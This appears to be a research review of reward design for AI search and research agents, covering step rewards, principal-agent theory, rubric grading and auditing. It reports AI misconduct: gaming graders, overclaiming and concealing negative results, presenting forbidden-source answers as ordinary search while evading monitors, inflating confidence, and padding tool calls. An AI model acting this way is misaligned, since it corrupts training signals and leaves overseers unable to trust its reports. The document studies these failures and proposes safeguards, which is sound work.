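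Chen and colleagues also report that, on the hardest questions, outcome-only training raised Qwen3-VL-4B's accuracy from 6.6% to 8.5% but lowered the judge's average score for the searches behind its right answers from 71.5 to 65.6. The accuracy figures correspond to only seven and nine right answers out of 106, so the fall in search score could easily be chance. Over all six sets, outcome-only training left search quality almost unchanged (82.1, compared with 82.0), while HaPRL raised it to 84.8.

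A further experiment trained Qwen3-VL-4B by rewarding only the answer, after a short first stage with one of the two rewards. This second stage added 6.1 points if the first stage had used HaPRL and 0.9 if it had used the other reward. The size of this effect is doubtful. The first stage made one pass over 400 questions, but five of the six HaPRL scores listed for it are the same, to two decimal places, as scores listed elsewhere for three passes.

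### Step rewards that did not help

The most obvious step reward for a search agent is one for retrieving relevant documents. StepSearch and SubSearch both use this kind of reward, and in the common test from *OASES* they had average F1 scores of 42.4 and 44.3. Search-R1, which has no step reward, scored 42.1, and R1-Searcher, which Liu and colleagues also class as outcome-only, scored 45.9. A third method, TIPS, rewards a search for making the right answer more likely according to a separate model, and it scored only 38.8. These agents did not all learn from the same questions, so the test doesn't isolate the effect of their rewards, but neither agent trained with a retrieval reward scored higher than the best outcome-only agent.

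Rewarding good steps in failed attempts can also make a search agent worse. When Zhang and colleagues gave CaRR's evidence bonus for wrong answers as well as right ones, the 4-billion-parameter model scored 0.3 to 3.5 points lower than with outcome-only training across all four benchmarks. When they gave the bonus only for right answers, it scored 2.8 to 12.7 points higher than with outcome-only training on the same benchmarks.

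They attribute this to some wrong attempts scoring above the group's average. Suppose one attempt out of eight is right and earns 1, two are wrong but well supported and earn 0.3 each, and five run out of context and earn nothing. The average is 0.2, so training reinforces the two wrong attempts along with the right one. This happens most often early in training, when right answers are rare.

An earlier method, E-GRPO, gives wrong attempts partial credit for finding the correct intermediate names. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, it scored lower than outcome-only training on BrowseComp at both model sizes and both context limits, but higher on two of the other benchmarks in every setting. ARBOR also adjusts the scores of wrong attempts, but by so little that a wrong attempt would rarely score above the average of a group that contains a right one.

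Process rewards based on a separate rubric for each question did poorly in Liu and colleagues' experiments. A language model wrote each rubric from the question and its reference answer. Compared with outcome-only training, accuracy was 1.3 points higher for the 4-billion-parameter model, the same for the 8-billion one and 4.1 points lower for the largest. Criteria drawn from comparing attempts but discarded after one use did better, though the largest model still scored 0.7 points below outcome-only training. ARBOR's gain at that size therefore depended on testing criteria and reusing them across questions.

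Dr.Credit beat outcome-only training by 3.5 points across three benchmarks, but by only 0.5 when the judge ignored what the agent had already found. In that version, a page can earn credit for evidence the agent already has, so the reward no longer distinguishes a useful search from a repeated one.

HaPRL similarly depended on its human references. Without them, the judge's scores raised Qwen3-VL-4B's accuracy only from 34.0% to 36.4%. When Chen and colleagues paired each question with a summary of someone's search for a different question, accuracy fell to 28.6%, which was lower than with no process reward and lower than before reinforcement learning.

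Feedback can also be too fine-grained. Wu, Kuang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Outcome Rewards*, gave a copy of the agent some short pieces of evidence about each question, along with any wrong answer the agent had reached, and used this copy as a teacher. The teacher's probabilities indicate which of the agent's steps still look sensible to a model that has seen the evidence. In most failed attempts, the method multiplies the penalty for each step by

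min(P_agent / P_teacher, 1 + ε),

where the two P's are the probabilities that the agent and the teacher give to the step, and ε limits the increase. If the teacher finds a step twice as likely as the agent does, the penalty is halved. The teacher changes only the size of the adjustment, while the final answer still decides its direction.

When Wu and colleagues applied this idea to every token separately, accuracy on part of BrowseComp was 11.8%, compared with 12.8% for outcome-only training. Treating each passage of reasoning and its tool call as one step raised accuracy to 14.5%. The step version scored 12.4% when the teacher was given only the information that an earlier answer was wrong, without the pieces of evidence.

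Training the agent to imitate the teacher directly also gave 11.8% and reduced the average search from 36.1 turns to 30.9. In a separate check on 50 training questions, the model needed 3.5 turns when it could see the evidence and 17.7 when it could not. An agent that copies such a teacher learns to stop early without the information that justified the teacher's stopping early.

After the full 100 training steps, the version with step rewards averaged 46.0% on three benchmarks, compared with 43.6% for outcome-only training. The two agents searched for about the same number of turns per question, 20.5 and 20.0. The steps the teacher favoured contained fewer queries and tended to check one specific fact, while those it marked down often contained several broad queries sent at once.

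## Can rewards for visible work produce only the appearance of work?

The step rewards that improved search agents relied on a grader that could identify useful steps. Dr.Credit, for example, lost most of its advantage when its judge could not distinguish new evidence from old. If a grader can detect only that work took place, the reward may increase the visible part of an investigation and reduce the rest.

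### Paying for what the principal can count

*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) starts from a dispute over paying teachers based on their students' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while critics expected them to neglect students' curiosity, creative thinking and communication, which the tests did not measure. In the paper's model, an agent divides its effort among several tasks, and the principal can reward only the tasks it can measure.

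Suppose an agent investigating a company divides its effort between useful search, u, and visible search, v. Useful search means comparing records and following up odd entries, which the investor cannot observe. Visible search means opening documents, which the investor can count. A unit of useful search is worth 4 to the investor and a unit of visible search is worth 1. The agent's cost is

u²/2 + v²/2 + uv/2 − 6(u + v).

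The last term makes the agent willing to do some work without any reward. The uv/2 term makes each kind of search more tiring when the agent does more of the other.

| Reward per unit of visible search | Useful search | Visible search | Value to the investor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 20.0 |
| 3 | 2.0 | 8.0 | 16.0 |
| −1 | 4.7 | 2.7 | 21.3 |

A reward of 3 doubles visible search and halves useful search, which leaves the investor with less. Each extra unit of visible search displaces half a unit of useful search, so the investor gains 1 and loses 2, for a net loss of 1. The reward that maximises the investor's value minus the agent's cost equals this net effect, so it is −1, a penalty for opening documents. If opening documents made useful search easier instead, the best reward would be above 1. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's general formula, the best reward also moves towards zero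 when the measure is noisy and the agent dislikes risk.

Their most extreme case is a home contractor. The homeowner can measure whether the work finishes on time but not the contractor's attention to detail, and the job is worthless without that attention. If an hour spent on finishing on time is as tiring as an hour spent on detail, any bonus for punctuality will lead the contractor to put all their effort into that. A fixed wage is then best, provided the contractor will do some work without a bonus.

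A search agent usually also earns a reward for its answer, which gives it some reason to search usefully, but that reason can be weak. In the original fraud example, reading the first batch of records raised the chance of a right answer by only 0.02, so a small bonus for opening files could easily add more to the agent's reward than reading them would.

### When watching makes an expert conform

Seeing more of an expert's work can also change which conclusions the expert acts on. *The Wrong Kind of Transparency* (Prat, 2005) studies experts who want the principal to think they are skilled. Its numerical example can describe a fund manager choosing between investments A and B, each equally likely to be the better one. Half of managers are skilled. A skilled manager always recognises when A is better but can only guess when B is better, and an unskilled one always guesses.

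If the client sees only whether the choice succeeded, the manager does best to follow its own analysis and is right 62.5% of the time. Suppose the client also sees which investment the manager chose, and expects an honest choice. If A turns out to be better, picking A raises the estimated chance that the manager is skilled from 1/2 to 2/3, while picking B proves the manager is unskilled. If B turns out to be better, either choice leaves the estimate at 1/2. Picking A therefore never makes the manager look worse than picking B, so a manager whose analysis favours B has a reason to ignore it. The client can't keep expecting honest choices, and managers end up making the same choice whatever they find. They are right half the time, and the client learns nothing about their skill.

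The harm depends on how uneven the managers' expertise is. If skilled managers also recognised B at least 75% of the time, they would keep following their analysis, and the client would only gain from seeing their choices. Prat also shows that a principal who is more likely to learn the consequences of an agent's actions can observe more of those actions without causing conformity. This supports combining feedback on steps with a reliable check of the answer.

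Fox and Van Weelden, in *Costly transparency*, find that seeing the consequences of an expert's action can also hurt the principal when one kind of mistake is worse than the other, because it can push the expert towards whichever action is most likely to prove right. For example, an investor might want to abandon a purchase at a 40% risk of fraud, but an analyst who wants to be proved right would still call the company honest.

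Prat's experts care about their reputation and have no contract that rewards results. He notes Bengt Holmström's 1979 result that extra information never hurts the principal in a standard moral hazard problem. A trainer who commits to a reward formula is closer to Holmström's setting. Prat's argument probably applies best to a judge model that scores whether a search looks like a good researcher's, since that judge could penalise an unusual but worthwhile query.

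### An evaluator who sees only part of the work

Many developers train models on people's judgements of which of two attempts is better. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, examine what happens when those people see only part of each attempt. Averaged over a policy's attempts,

apparent value = true value + overestimation − underestimation.

Training on the evaluator's judgements favours the policy with the highest apparent value. If that policy is not the best one, and the best one does not look best, the favoured policy has a higher apparent value but a lower true value than the best policy. The evaluator must therefore overestimate the favoured policy more, underestimate it less, or both. Lang and colleagues call the greater overestimation *deceptive inflation*. They call the smaller underestimation *overjustification*, in which the agent gives up some true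 value to make sure the evaluator notices its work. Their proof assumes that the same events always look the same to the evaluator.

Lang and colleagues give the example of an agent that installs software and can hide error messages. An evaluator who finds no message in the log cannot tell whether the agent skipped a step or hid a failure. If the evaluator rarely suspects a hidden failure, the agent gets the best ratings by hiding error messages. In another example, a successful installation normally leaves no message. An evaluator who mistakes this for idleness will push the agent to produce long logs that the user would prefer not to see. Lang and colleagues compare this with a doctoral student who spends a whole weekly meeting describing past work, when fifteen minutes would have left time to plan the next steps.

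They also trained agents in simulations of both examples. The agents' behaviour changed at the levels of suspicion the theory predicted, with four exceptions in the second example. Accounting for what the evaluator could see led to the best behaviour in three of four test cases, though they attribute one of those three successes to luck. The problems were very small, and the evaluator was simulated.

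Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) later tested language models that search, in *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games*. They gave agents access to a forbidden source of correct answers and trained them for task success. Three models that had used the source in less than 1% of attempts before training used it in nearly all attempts afterward. In 5% to 15% of attempts, they also presented what they took from it as the result of ordinary searching. The reward did not depend on how the agent got its answer, so this finding counts against outcome-only rewards at least as much as against process-rich ones.

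Adding a fixed monitor that penalised suspected deception did not reliably help. Two of the models still used the forbidden source almost every time, and the third did so in 37% of attempts. Rule-breaking fell early in training, then returned as the agents found ways past the monitor. Li and colleagues instead kept training the monitor as the agent changed, and had a separate verifier check its accusations against the full trajectory. Use of the forbidden source fell to almost zero, and the agents answered 38% to 47% of questions correctly without it, compared with 16% to 33% before training.

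Pressure in a prompt can also produce an inflated report. *DecepEval* (2026) describes an agent that knew its work was defective but, under evaluation pressure, overstated how much it had finished. Without the pressure, it truthfully reported that it had not delivered the work. In *The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma*, Lovén, Do and colleagues (2026) prove a related result about stated confidence, which an agent has reason to inflate if high enough confidence lets it act without approval.

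### Making agents use their budget

In a 2026 experiment, Claude Opus 4.6 had to learn a hidden judge's preferences from the scores the judge gave to writing samples. The agent could request up to 10,000 scores but normally stopped well short of that. The experimenters then told it that the final evaluation would unlock only after it had used 95% of them. It used nearly all of its budget but gained little from the extra scores. Late in its attempts, it requested very large batches of scores for prompts it had already tested.

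Asking the agent to work harder after every submission also went badly. In 13 of 15 attempts, it eventually stopped requesting scores, claiming to have run out of useful ideas, with more than half its budget left on average.

Other changes worked better. Telling the agent that a high score was achievable, and suggesting how to explore, improved its results without making it use more of the budget. The search became longer and more productive when a fresh copy of the agent, given a summary and all the earlier files, took over after each submission. Together these changes roughly doubled the final score at every budget tested. The experiment shows that an agent can comply with a demand for effort without doing useful work, though it used instructions and software rather than training rewards and covered only one kind of task.

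In *One Policy Is Enough*, Dariani, Wu and colleagues (2026) saw a more extreme failure during training. They taught a 7-billion-parameter model to answer chemistry questions by calling tools, using reference solutions that averaged 3.15 calls. One reward gave credit for every reference call the agent made and did not penalize other calls. The agent learned to make 18.33 calls per question, about half of which repeated a tool it had already used. It made 98% of the reference calls, but in 97% of attempts it reached the call limit without giving an answer.

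Dariani and colleagues then tried rewards that also depended on the share of the agent's calls that belonged to the reference solution. The average number of calls fell to about 3.1, and every attempt ended with an answer.

However, choosing better tool calls didn't always lead to better answers. In the main experiment, three models first imitated reference solutions and then trained on one of the improved rewards, which does not check the final answer. After this second stage, all three chose tools more accurately. Answer accuracy rose by 2.5 to 3 points for two models but fell from 69.5% to 64.0% for the third. That fall was only 11 of 200 questions, so chance may explain part of it.

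Longer work can also give an agent more chances to exploit a flawed measure. *SpecBench* (2026) tracked reward hacking (high scores without the intended work) as coding agents searched for better programs. More searching did not reliably reduce reward hacking, and the most severe cases often got worse.

### Rewards for the number of tool calls

The LexiHorizon bonus from Nong and colleagues, which grows until the thirtieth tool call, is one of several rewards based on how much an agent searches. Wang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *DR-MMSearchAgent*, use a target instead, to guard against both stopping early and searching needlessly. They train agents that answer questions about images by searching, a task on which an earlier system had settled into just two rounds of tool use. Their reward is

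0.7 × correct + 0.2 × format + 0.1 × exp(−(N − μ)² / (2σ²)),

where N is the number of tool calls, μ is the target and σ sets how quickly the reward falls away from it. After a right answer, the target is lower and the tolerance wider. After a wrong one, the target is higher and the tolerance narrower, because Wang and colleagues assume that the agent failed for lack of evidence.

With a target of 4 and σ of 1.2, the best reported setting, four calls earn the full 0.1, two earn 0.025 and eight earn almost nothing. An agent therefore can't keep increasing its reward by adding calls, and a right answer always outweighs the call count. But the formula doesn't depend on what the calls found. If every attempt at a question is wrong but correctly formatted, the attempts' rewards differ only because of the number of calls, so training pushes the agent towards the target even if the calls are useless.

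Adding this term raised accuracy by 1.1 points in one comparison and 1.5 in another. It also seems to have made attempts slightly shorter, so the improvement probably didn't come from more searching.

Other methods discourage excessive searching. *SearchArt* (2026) reduces the reward for long attempts and sharply penalises repetitive loops. *SAAS* (2026) penalises unnecessary searches, but only when the answer is fully correct. For questions that need searching, it treats the fewest searches in any correct attempt as enough. But that attempt may have been a guess, in which case the rule would treat careful reading as unnecessary.

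### Safeguards and the evidence for them

One safeguard is to reward steps only when the final answer is right, as LexiHorizon, CaRR and HaPRL do. CaRR provides the clearest test: its evidence bonus helped when limited to right answers and hurt when it was also given for wrong ones. This safeguard offers little protection when right answers are easy to guess. In the fraud example, an agent that always answers "no fraud" could open documents without reading them and usually get the bonus.

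Rewarding verified evidence addresses that weakness more directly. *Fathom-DeepResearch* (2025) uses a judge model to label each tool call and penalises redundant calls, even in correct attempts. It also gives limited credit for new, useful searches in wrong attempts, although CaRR's results suggest this is risky. Dr.Credit's closely matched comparison is better evidence that rewarding new information can help.

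Li and colleagues' verifier first checks that the behaviour and evidence the monitor quotes appear in the record. When the researchers removed this simple text check, the verifier accepted about half of the monitor's false claims, and the agent went back to using the forbidden source in 99.9% of attempts.

Developers can also keep some graders out of training. If an agent's score rises with the training grader but not with an outside one, the agent may be learning only what the training grader rewards. ARBOR and Dr.Credit both kept their advantage under outside graders.

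*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) used an investigating agent to find when reward hacking began in six controlled training runs. The agent identified hacking through self-praise fairly easily once it could compare early, middle and late versions of the model, but it needed a larger budget to find hacking based on wording.

This is evidence that outside checks can detect a problem, not that they can prevent the agent from learning it. An outside grader also becomes less independent if developers repeatedly use its scores to choose which version of a model to keep.

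## How can research be rewarded when there is no answer key?

Rewarding a final answer requires something to compare it with, which only some kinds of research eventually provide in full.

| Product of research | What the principal can check | What remains a matter of judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast | Whether the event happened | Whether the stated probability was reasonable |
| Replication | Whether a new run gives the same result | Whether a failed run refutes the finding |
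| Benchmark result | The score, almost at once | Whether the method did what the benchmark was meant to test |
| Literature review | Whether the cited sources support each claim | Whether the review missed something important |
| Research plan | The results, if someone carries it out | Whether another plan would have worked better |
| Argument that an AI system is safe | Some of its premises, such as test results | Whether the system stays safe in situations nobody tested |

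Peer review judges research quality only roughly. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, had two committees review the same papers. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of their decisions, and repeating the review process would have rejected about half of the accepted papers.

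### Rewards based on a noisy signal

A firm hires a consultant to predict whether a new product will be profitable in the long run. The firm has to pay the consultant years before the answer is known, when it can see only early sales. Xia (2025), in *Expert Incentives under Partially Contractible States*, works out what the firm can achieve in this position. If there are only two possible states, such as profitable and unprofitable, even a slightly informative signal is enough to motivate any investigation the consultant is able to do.

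Suppose an investor will never learn for certain whether a company is fraudulent, but has a preliminary check that gives the right result 70% of the time in either case. The investor would like to pay 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Paying 1.75 when the agent's answer matches the check and charging 0.75 when it doesn't has the same effect on average:

- a right answer earns 0.7 × 1.75 − 0.3 × 0.75 = 1
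- a wrong answer earns 0.3 × 1.75 − 0.7 × 0.75 = 0.

The agent therefore has the same incentive to investigate as if the investor could see the truth. Xia's principal cannot charge the agent, so it adds 0.75 to both payments, making them 2.5 for a match and 0 for a mismatch. A right answer still earns 1 more on average than a wrong one, but a wrong answer now earns an average of 0.75, for which the principal gets nothing in return.

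If the check is right with probability a, the payment for a match has to be 1/(2a − 1), which is 10 for a check that is right 55% of the time and 50 for one that is right 51% of the time. Xia sets no upper limit on payments, so the principal can always pay enough. With a limit of 1, as in most of the scoring-rule models, a check that is right 70% of the time would make the expected payment for a right answer only 0.4 higher than for a wrong one, which would be too little to motivate some worthwhile investigations. GRPO rescales rewards, so the size of the payment hardly matters there, but the model needs more attempts to learn the same thing from a noisier signal.

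The principal has to give away more with some noisy signals than with others. Xia compares the 70% check with one that is right 50% of the time in the first state and 80% in the second. To make a right answer worth 1 more than a wrong one in both states, the principal has to give away 1.17 in the first state and 0.87 in the second with the second check, compared with 0.75 in each with the 70% check.

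When there are more than two possible states, the signal must also differ between them. If a check gives the same results for fraud and honest bookkeeping errors, no reward based on it can motivate the agent to find out which one occurred.

The result also assumes that the agent can predict the signal only by learning about the state. A consultant who can find out which products sell well at first has a reason to study early sales instead of lasting profits. Likewise, when the signal is a grader's opinion, an agent that can learn the grader's tastes may have a reason to study those instead of the state.

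### Turning published papers into rubrics

A trainer may get no feedback on a research plan until someone carries it out, which could take months. *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (Goel, Hazra et al., 2025) instead uses a model to grade each plan against criteria that other models extracted from a published paper.

The first step is to write the questions and criteria. A language model, Llama 4 Maverick, reads a paper and picks out up to three of its ideas. For each one, it describes the problem the researchers faced, lists 15 features that a good plan would need and writes a reference solution. A second model, Claude 4 Sonnet, cuts each list to ten criteria and keeps only the best set. This produced 6,872 training problems from machine-learning papers alone.

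A Qwen3 model with 30 billion parameters then writes a plan, having seen only the problem. A frozen copy of the same model, which training does not change, grades the plan with the criteria and reference solution in front of it. It lists the plan's weaknesses and then goes through the criteria one by one. A criterion counts as satisfied only if the relevant part of the plan also follows seven general guidelines, such as being specific and having no overlooked flaws. The reward is

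satisfied criteria / all criteria − 1 if the plan breaks the format,

where the format includes a limit of 750 words. A plan that satisfies seven of ten criteria earns 0.7, or −0.3 if it is too long. Without the limit, plans grew much longer during training, since a longer plan is more likely to touch on each criterion.

The grader is no more capable than the writer, but it has information the writer lacks. This information made a large difference in tests with a smaller model as the writer. According to Claude 4 Sonnet's grades, the smaller model's plans satisfied 12.0% of criteria before training and 29.7% afterwards. After training with a grader that lacked the criteria for each problem, they satisfied only 20.9%, and with one that lacked the general guidelines, 19.8%. Training the model to imitate the reference solutions lowered the figure to 3.4%.

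Goel and colleagues then asked 25 machine-learning experts to compare plans from the larger model before and after training. Three experts reviewed each of 100 problems and had 45 minutes for each comparison. They preferred the trained model's plan 70% of the time and gave its plans an average score of 7.9 out of 10, compared with 7.3 for the original model's. They also judged that 84% of the criteria were necessary for a good plan.

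The experts' more detailed answers were more mixed. They thought the trained model's plan proposed a more thorough investigation in 72.5% of comparisons, but was more feasible in only 36.4% and clearer in 43.7%. The training grader missed this weakness. As training went on, it scored the plans higher on economy of cost and effort, while Claude 4 Sonnet scored them lower.

After about 120 training steps, the training grader's overall scores kept rising but no longer matched Claude 4 Sonnet's. The plans had begun to include unnecessary detail, which may have led the weaker grader to score them too highly. Goel and colleagues used the model from step 100, which they could choose only because they had a stronger grader to compare with. A developer training the strongest available model would need people to provide that comparison.

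Even strong graders are unreliable on a single plan. Agreement between the majority verdict of three leading models and the experts' consensus had a Cohen's kappa of 0.297, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Such grades can still push training in the right direction when averaged over many plans.

The criteria also favour what the original researchers happened to do. One problem is to improve the instructions that language models receive about software tools. One criterion is that the plan use a trial-and-error method modelled on how people learn to use tools, which does not appear in the problem statement. A plan with a different but equally good method would lose that point. Nobody carried out any of the plans, so the study shows which plans experts preferred, but not whether those plans would have led to better research.

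### Criteria built from evidence

No single source paper can supply the criteria for grading a literature review, and a model that writes criteria from the question alone may lack information about what a good answer contains. Two methods from 2026 have a model do some research before it writes the criteria.

*DEEPRUBRIC* (Zhu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) produces the criteria first and then writes a question to fit them. A model takes a topic from a document collection, splits it into narrower questions and looks for documents that answer each one. It keeps only the questions for which it finds evidence and splits those again, up to three levels deep. The narrowest questions become the criteria, and the model works back up through the levels to write one broad research question that covers them. A second model checks that the documents support the criteria and that the question calls for them.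 It revises or discards the pairs of questions and criteria that fail, which left about 9,000 pairs.

The agent trains on

0.5 × rubric + 0.2 × format + 0.2 × citations + 0.1 × searching,

where the last term rewards making enough use of the search tools. An 8-billion-parameter agent trained this way matched or beat DR Tulu, an earlier agent of the same size that also trained on rubrics, with about one thirteenth of the computing time for reinforcement learning. That comparison leaves out the work of building and checking the rubrics, which Zhu and colleagues gave to larger commercial and open models.

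*Deep Research as Rubric for Reinforcement Learning* (Mei, Gu and colleagues, 2026) starts with a question and then builds a rubric for it. An agent researches the question over several rounds, looking for facts, constraints and common mistakes. A model then turns these into yes-or-no criteria, some of which forbid an error instead of requiring a fact. The reward for a response is the share of criteria it meets. With rubrics by GPT-5 and only 1,000 training questions, the trained agent scored 73.7 on ResearchQA and 43.0 on DeepResearchBench, 3.8 and 3.2 points above the best rival of similar size.

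The model being trained can also write its own rubrics. When Mei and colleagues tried this, the first round improved results on exam-style questions but hurt performance on research tasks. Two further rounds recovered much of the lost performance. The clearest gains were therefore on tests with an answer key, which is weak support for letting a model set its own standards on tasks without one.

Because of DeepRubric's order, an agent is unlikely to lose points for omitting something the question didn't require. But its questions are limited to those a fixed document collection can answer, while Mei and colleagues' method can start from a question that a person actually asked. Under both methods, as with Dr.Credit's rubrics, an agent earns nothing for an important finding that the criteria omit.

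A rubric applied to a finished report gives partial credit, but like an answer key it scores only the final product, so the trainer has to infer effort from the result. A guessed statement earns as much as one the agent spent an hour establishing. The small search term in DeepRubric's reward and Dr.Credit's page-by-page grading do score the process.

### What agents do with an open question

Kirgis and colleagues gave agents the central questions of two machine-learning papers that were not yet public, then had those papers' authors review the results. Each agent ran Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 of model use and separate credit for running experiments. The agents handled all the engineering without help, but the reviewers gave their papers a 2 and a 1 on a scale from 1 to 6, both clear rejections.

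In trial runs, the agents had settled on an approach too quickly. The researchers therefore told them to explore for at least 48 hours before writing, unless a second copy of the model judged that they had done enough. One agent planned 42 hours of exploration but stopped after five, when its first method showed basic positive results. The other tried six approaches on small or artificial datasets and rejected them all within 14 hours. With about 110 hours left, it spent the rest of the project defending the claim that no approach of that kind would work. Both agents finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

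The agents also had AI reviewers to consult. The copy they used as a reviewer never recommended acceptance in about fifteen rounds of revision, and it raised many of the objections that the human reviewers later made. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, and they gave too much weight to the one outside reviewing tool that had rated their early drafts favourably. Kirgis and colleagues suggest that an AI reviewer might make a useful training reward. But since both papers were bad, we can't tell from this experiment whether these reviewers would recognise a good one.

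Spending more did not fix the problem when the researchers repeated one project with GPT-5.6 Sol. It used the whole $3,000 in just over two days and still ran experiments too small to support its conclusions. The evidence covers only two questions, the reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers, and stronger models have come out since.

In *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch*, Fei, Liu and colleagues (2026) present a much broader but less detailed study. They built 100 tasks from published science, 70 open-ended and 30 with a score to improve, and ran eight combinations of model and agent software on each. A judge agent then read the code, logs, data and final report from all 800 attempts and looked for 45 kinds of failure.

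| Failure | Share of attempts |
|---|---|
| Found a critical flaw in its own work and reported the conclusion anyway | 82.5% |
| Overclaimed, concealing negative results | 78.1% |
| Drew a conclusion that its method did not support | 77.5% |
| Described a method that its code did not carry out | 72.1% |

A rubric grader that reads only the report would probably miss the last of these, and might even give credit for the method described. Basic engineering failures, such as crashes, made up only 7.9% of the failures the judge recorded.

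The first figure needs some caution because Fei and colleagues place the failure it measures in a group that even their human experts found hard to label consistently. The second is hard to reconcile with the results of Kirgis and colleagues, who found no sign that their agents hid or misrepresented experiments to strengthen a conclusion, and who saw them give up attractive claims when the results contradicted them. The two teams define misconduct differently, and Kirgis and colleagues had told the main agent to double-check its helpers, which led it to catch five false or invented results.

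Giving the agent a score to improve didn't guarantee honest work. One task from Fei and colleagues was to learn the solution of an equation from training data, but the accompanying notes contained the exact solution. The agent submitted that formula and got almost no error without opening the data.

A sound score can still conceal how an agent works. In *Beyond Final Scores*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave seven models 36 long engineering and research tasks with automatic scoring from 0 to 1. GPT-5.5 averaged 0.663 and Gemini 3.1 Pro 0.652, but they got there differently:

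| | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Speed and quality of progress towards a good solution | 0.555 | 0.555 |
| Turning ideas into working code | 0.958 | 0.889 |
| Keeping gains and recovering from setbacks | 0.858 | 0.920 |
| Share of its eventual best score reached in the first scored version | 45.3% | 83.7% |
| Scored versions per attempt | 10.1 | 2.5 |

Gemini started well but then tried little else. This partly explains why it scored better on keeping its gains, since an agent that makes fewer changes has fewer setbacks. A reward based on the final score would be nearly equal for the two models, although one mainly needs to explore for longer and the other needs to keep more of what it finds. The researchers also looked for new ideas in each model's best solution to each task, and found only three among the 252 solutions.

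### Auditing a few reports or grading them all

A principal with a limited budget for grading can read every report quickly or a few of them thoroughly. Thorough reading reveals more. On 50 attempts that human experts had labelled, a model that read the transcript in one pass found 63.5% of the failures the experts had marked, while Fei and colleagues' judge agent, which could open files and run code, found 80.7%. The judge agent also agreed more closely with the experts (a kappa of 0.75, compared with 0.53 for the single pass).

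Whether the extra accuracy is worth its cost depends on how well the quick grade separates careful reports from careless ones. Suppose careful reports pass a quick grade 60% of the time and careless ones 50%. A thorough audit passes 90% of careful reports and 30% of careless ones, but costs twenty times as much. For the difference in pass rates to reach two standard errors, a trainer needs about 196 quick grades of each kind of report or four audits of each. Four audits cost as much as 80 quick grades, so auditing is cheaper. If only 40% of careless reports passed the quick grade, 48 quick grades of each kind would be enough, and quick grading would be cheaper.

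An agent that already knows these odds responds to how much more reward it can expect from careful work than from careless work. If passing earns 1, quickly grading every report makes that difference 0.10. Auditing one report in twenty costs the same, but the difference is only 0.03 because most reports aren't audited. The principal can compensate with a larger reward for passing an audit, unless rewards are capped.

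Both calculations assume that the quick grader's mistakes are random. An agent in training can learn what causes them, as Goel and colleagues' model seems to have done after step 120. If careless reports start to pass as often as careful ones because they contain the right phrases, quick grading no longer rewards care, and more quick grading won't help. This is a good reason to include some audits in any long training run, even when quick grading is more efficient at the start. Agents might learn to exploit audits too. Fei and colleagues used their judge only to diagnose failures, so their results don't show how accurate it would remain if an agent were trained on its verdicts.

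The two can also work together. In a scheme from *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (2026), a cheap auditor screens every answer, and an expensive judge reviews the answers it flags plus a random share of the rest. If the random review finds a mistake the auditor missed, both the auditor and the agent that wrote the answer can lose reward, so the auditor gains nothing by leaving mistakes unflagged. The trainer has to give the randomly reviewed answers extra weight to make up for those the judge didn't review. At a review rate of 5%, each counts twenty times, which makes the training signal erratic. *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation* (2024) offers some experimental support for mixing, since it found that cheap and expensive labels together worked substantially better than either alone under some conditions.

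Audits can also target scores that seem likely to be wrong. The first judge in *OmniStepBench* (2026), a test of AI agents, sometimes gave credit for empty files or for runs in which the agent had done nothing of substance. Fixed rules now pick out suspicious scores, and a judge from a different model family sets a score to zero if the record doesn't support it. Such rules find only the kinds of mistakes that somebody anticipated. A random sample can reveal other kinds and gives an unbiased estimate of how common they are.

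A few random audits can reveal that an agent is routinely careless, but finding a rare but serious lapse takes many more. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), which proposes checking whether a laboratory's staff still understand the research that AI does for them, calculates that 17 random audits have a 99% chance of finding at least one failure if a quarter of the work would fail. By the same formula, 1 − (1 − failure rate)ⁿ for n audits, a 99% chance requires 90 audits at a failure rate of 5% and 459 at a rate of 1%.

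Comparing several agents' reports with each other may not remove the need for audits. In simulations from *Spot Check Equivalence* (2024), this comparison worked well for eliciting high effort but poorly when everyone made little effort, because each agent's score then depended on other careless reports. *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth* (2016) proves that, under fairly natural conditions, adding peer comparison to spot checks means the principal has to check more often. Otherwise the agents may all do better by agreeing on an answer that takes no work. Copies of one language model could reach such an agreement without communicating, since they tend to make the same guesses.
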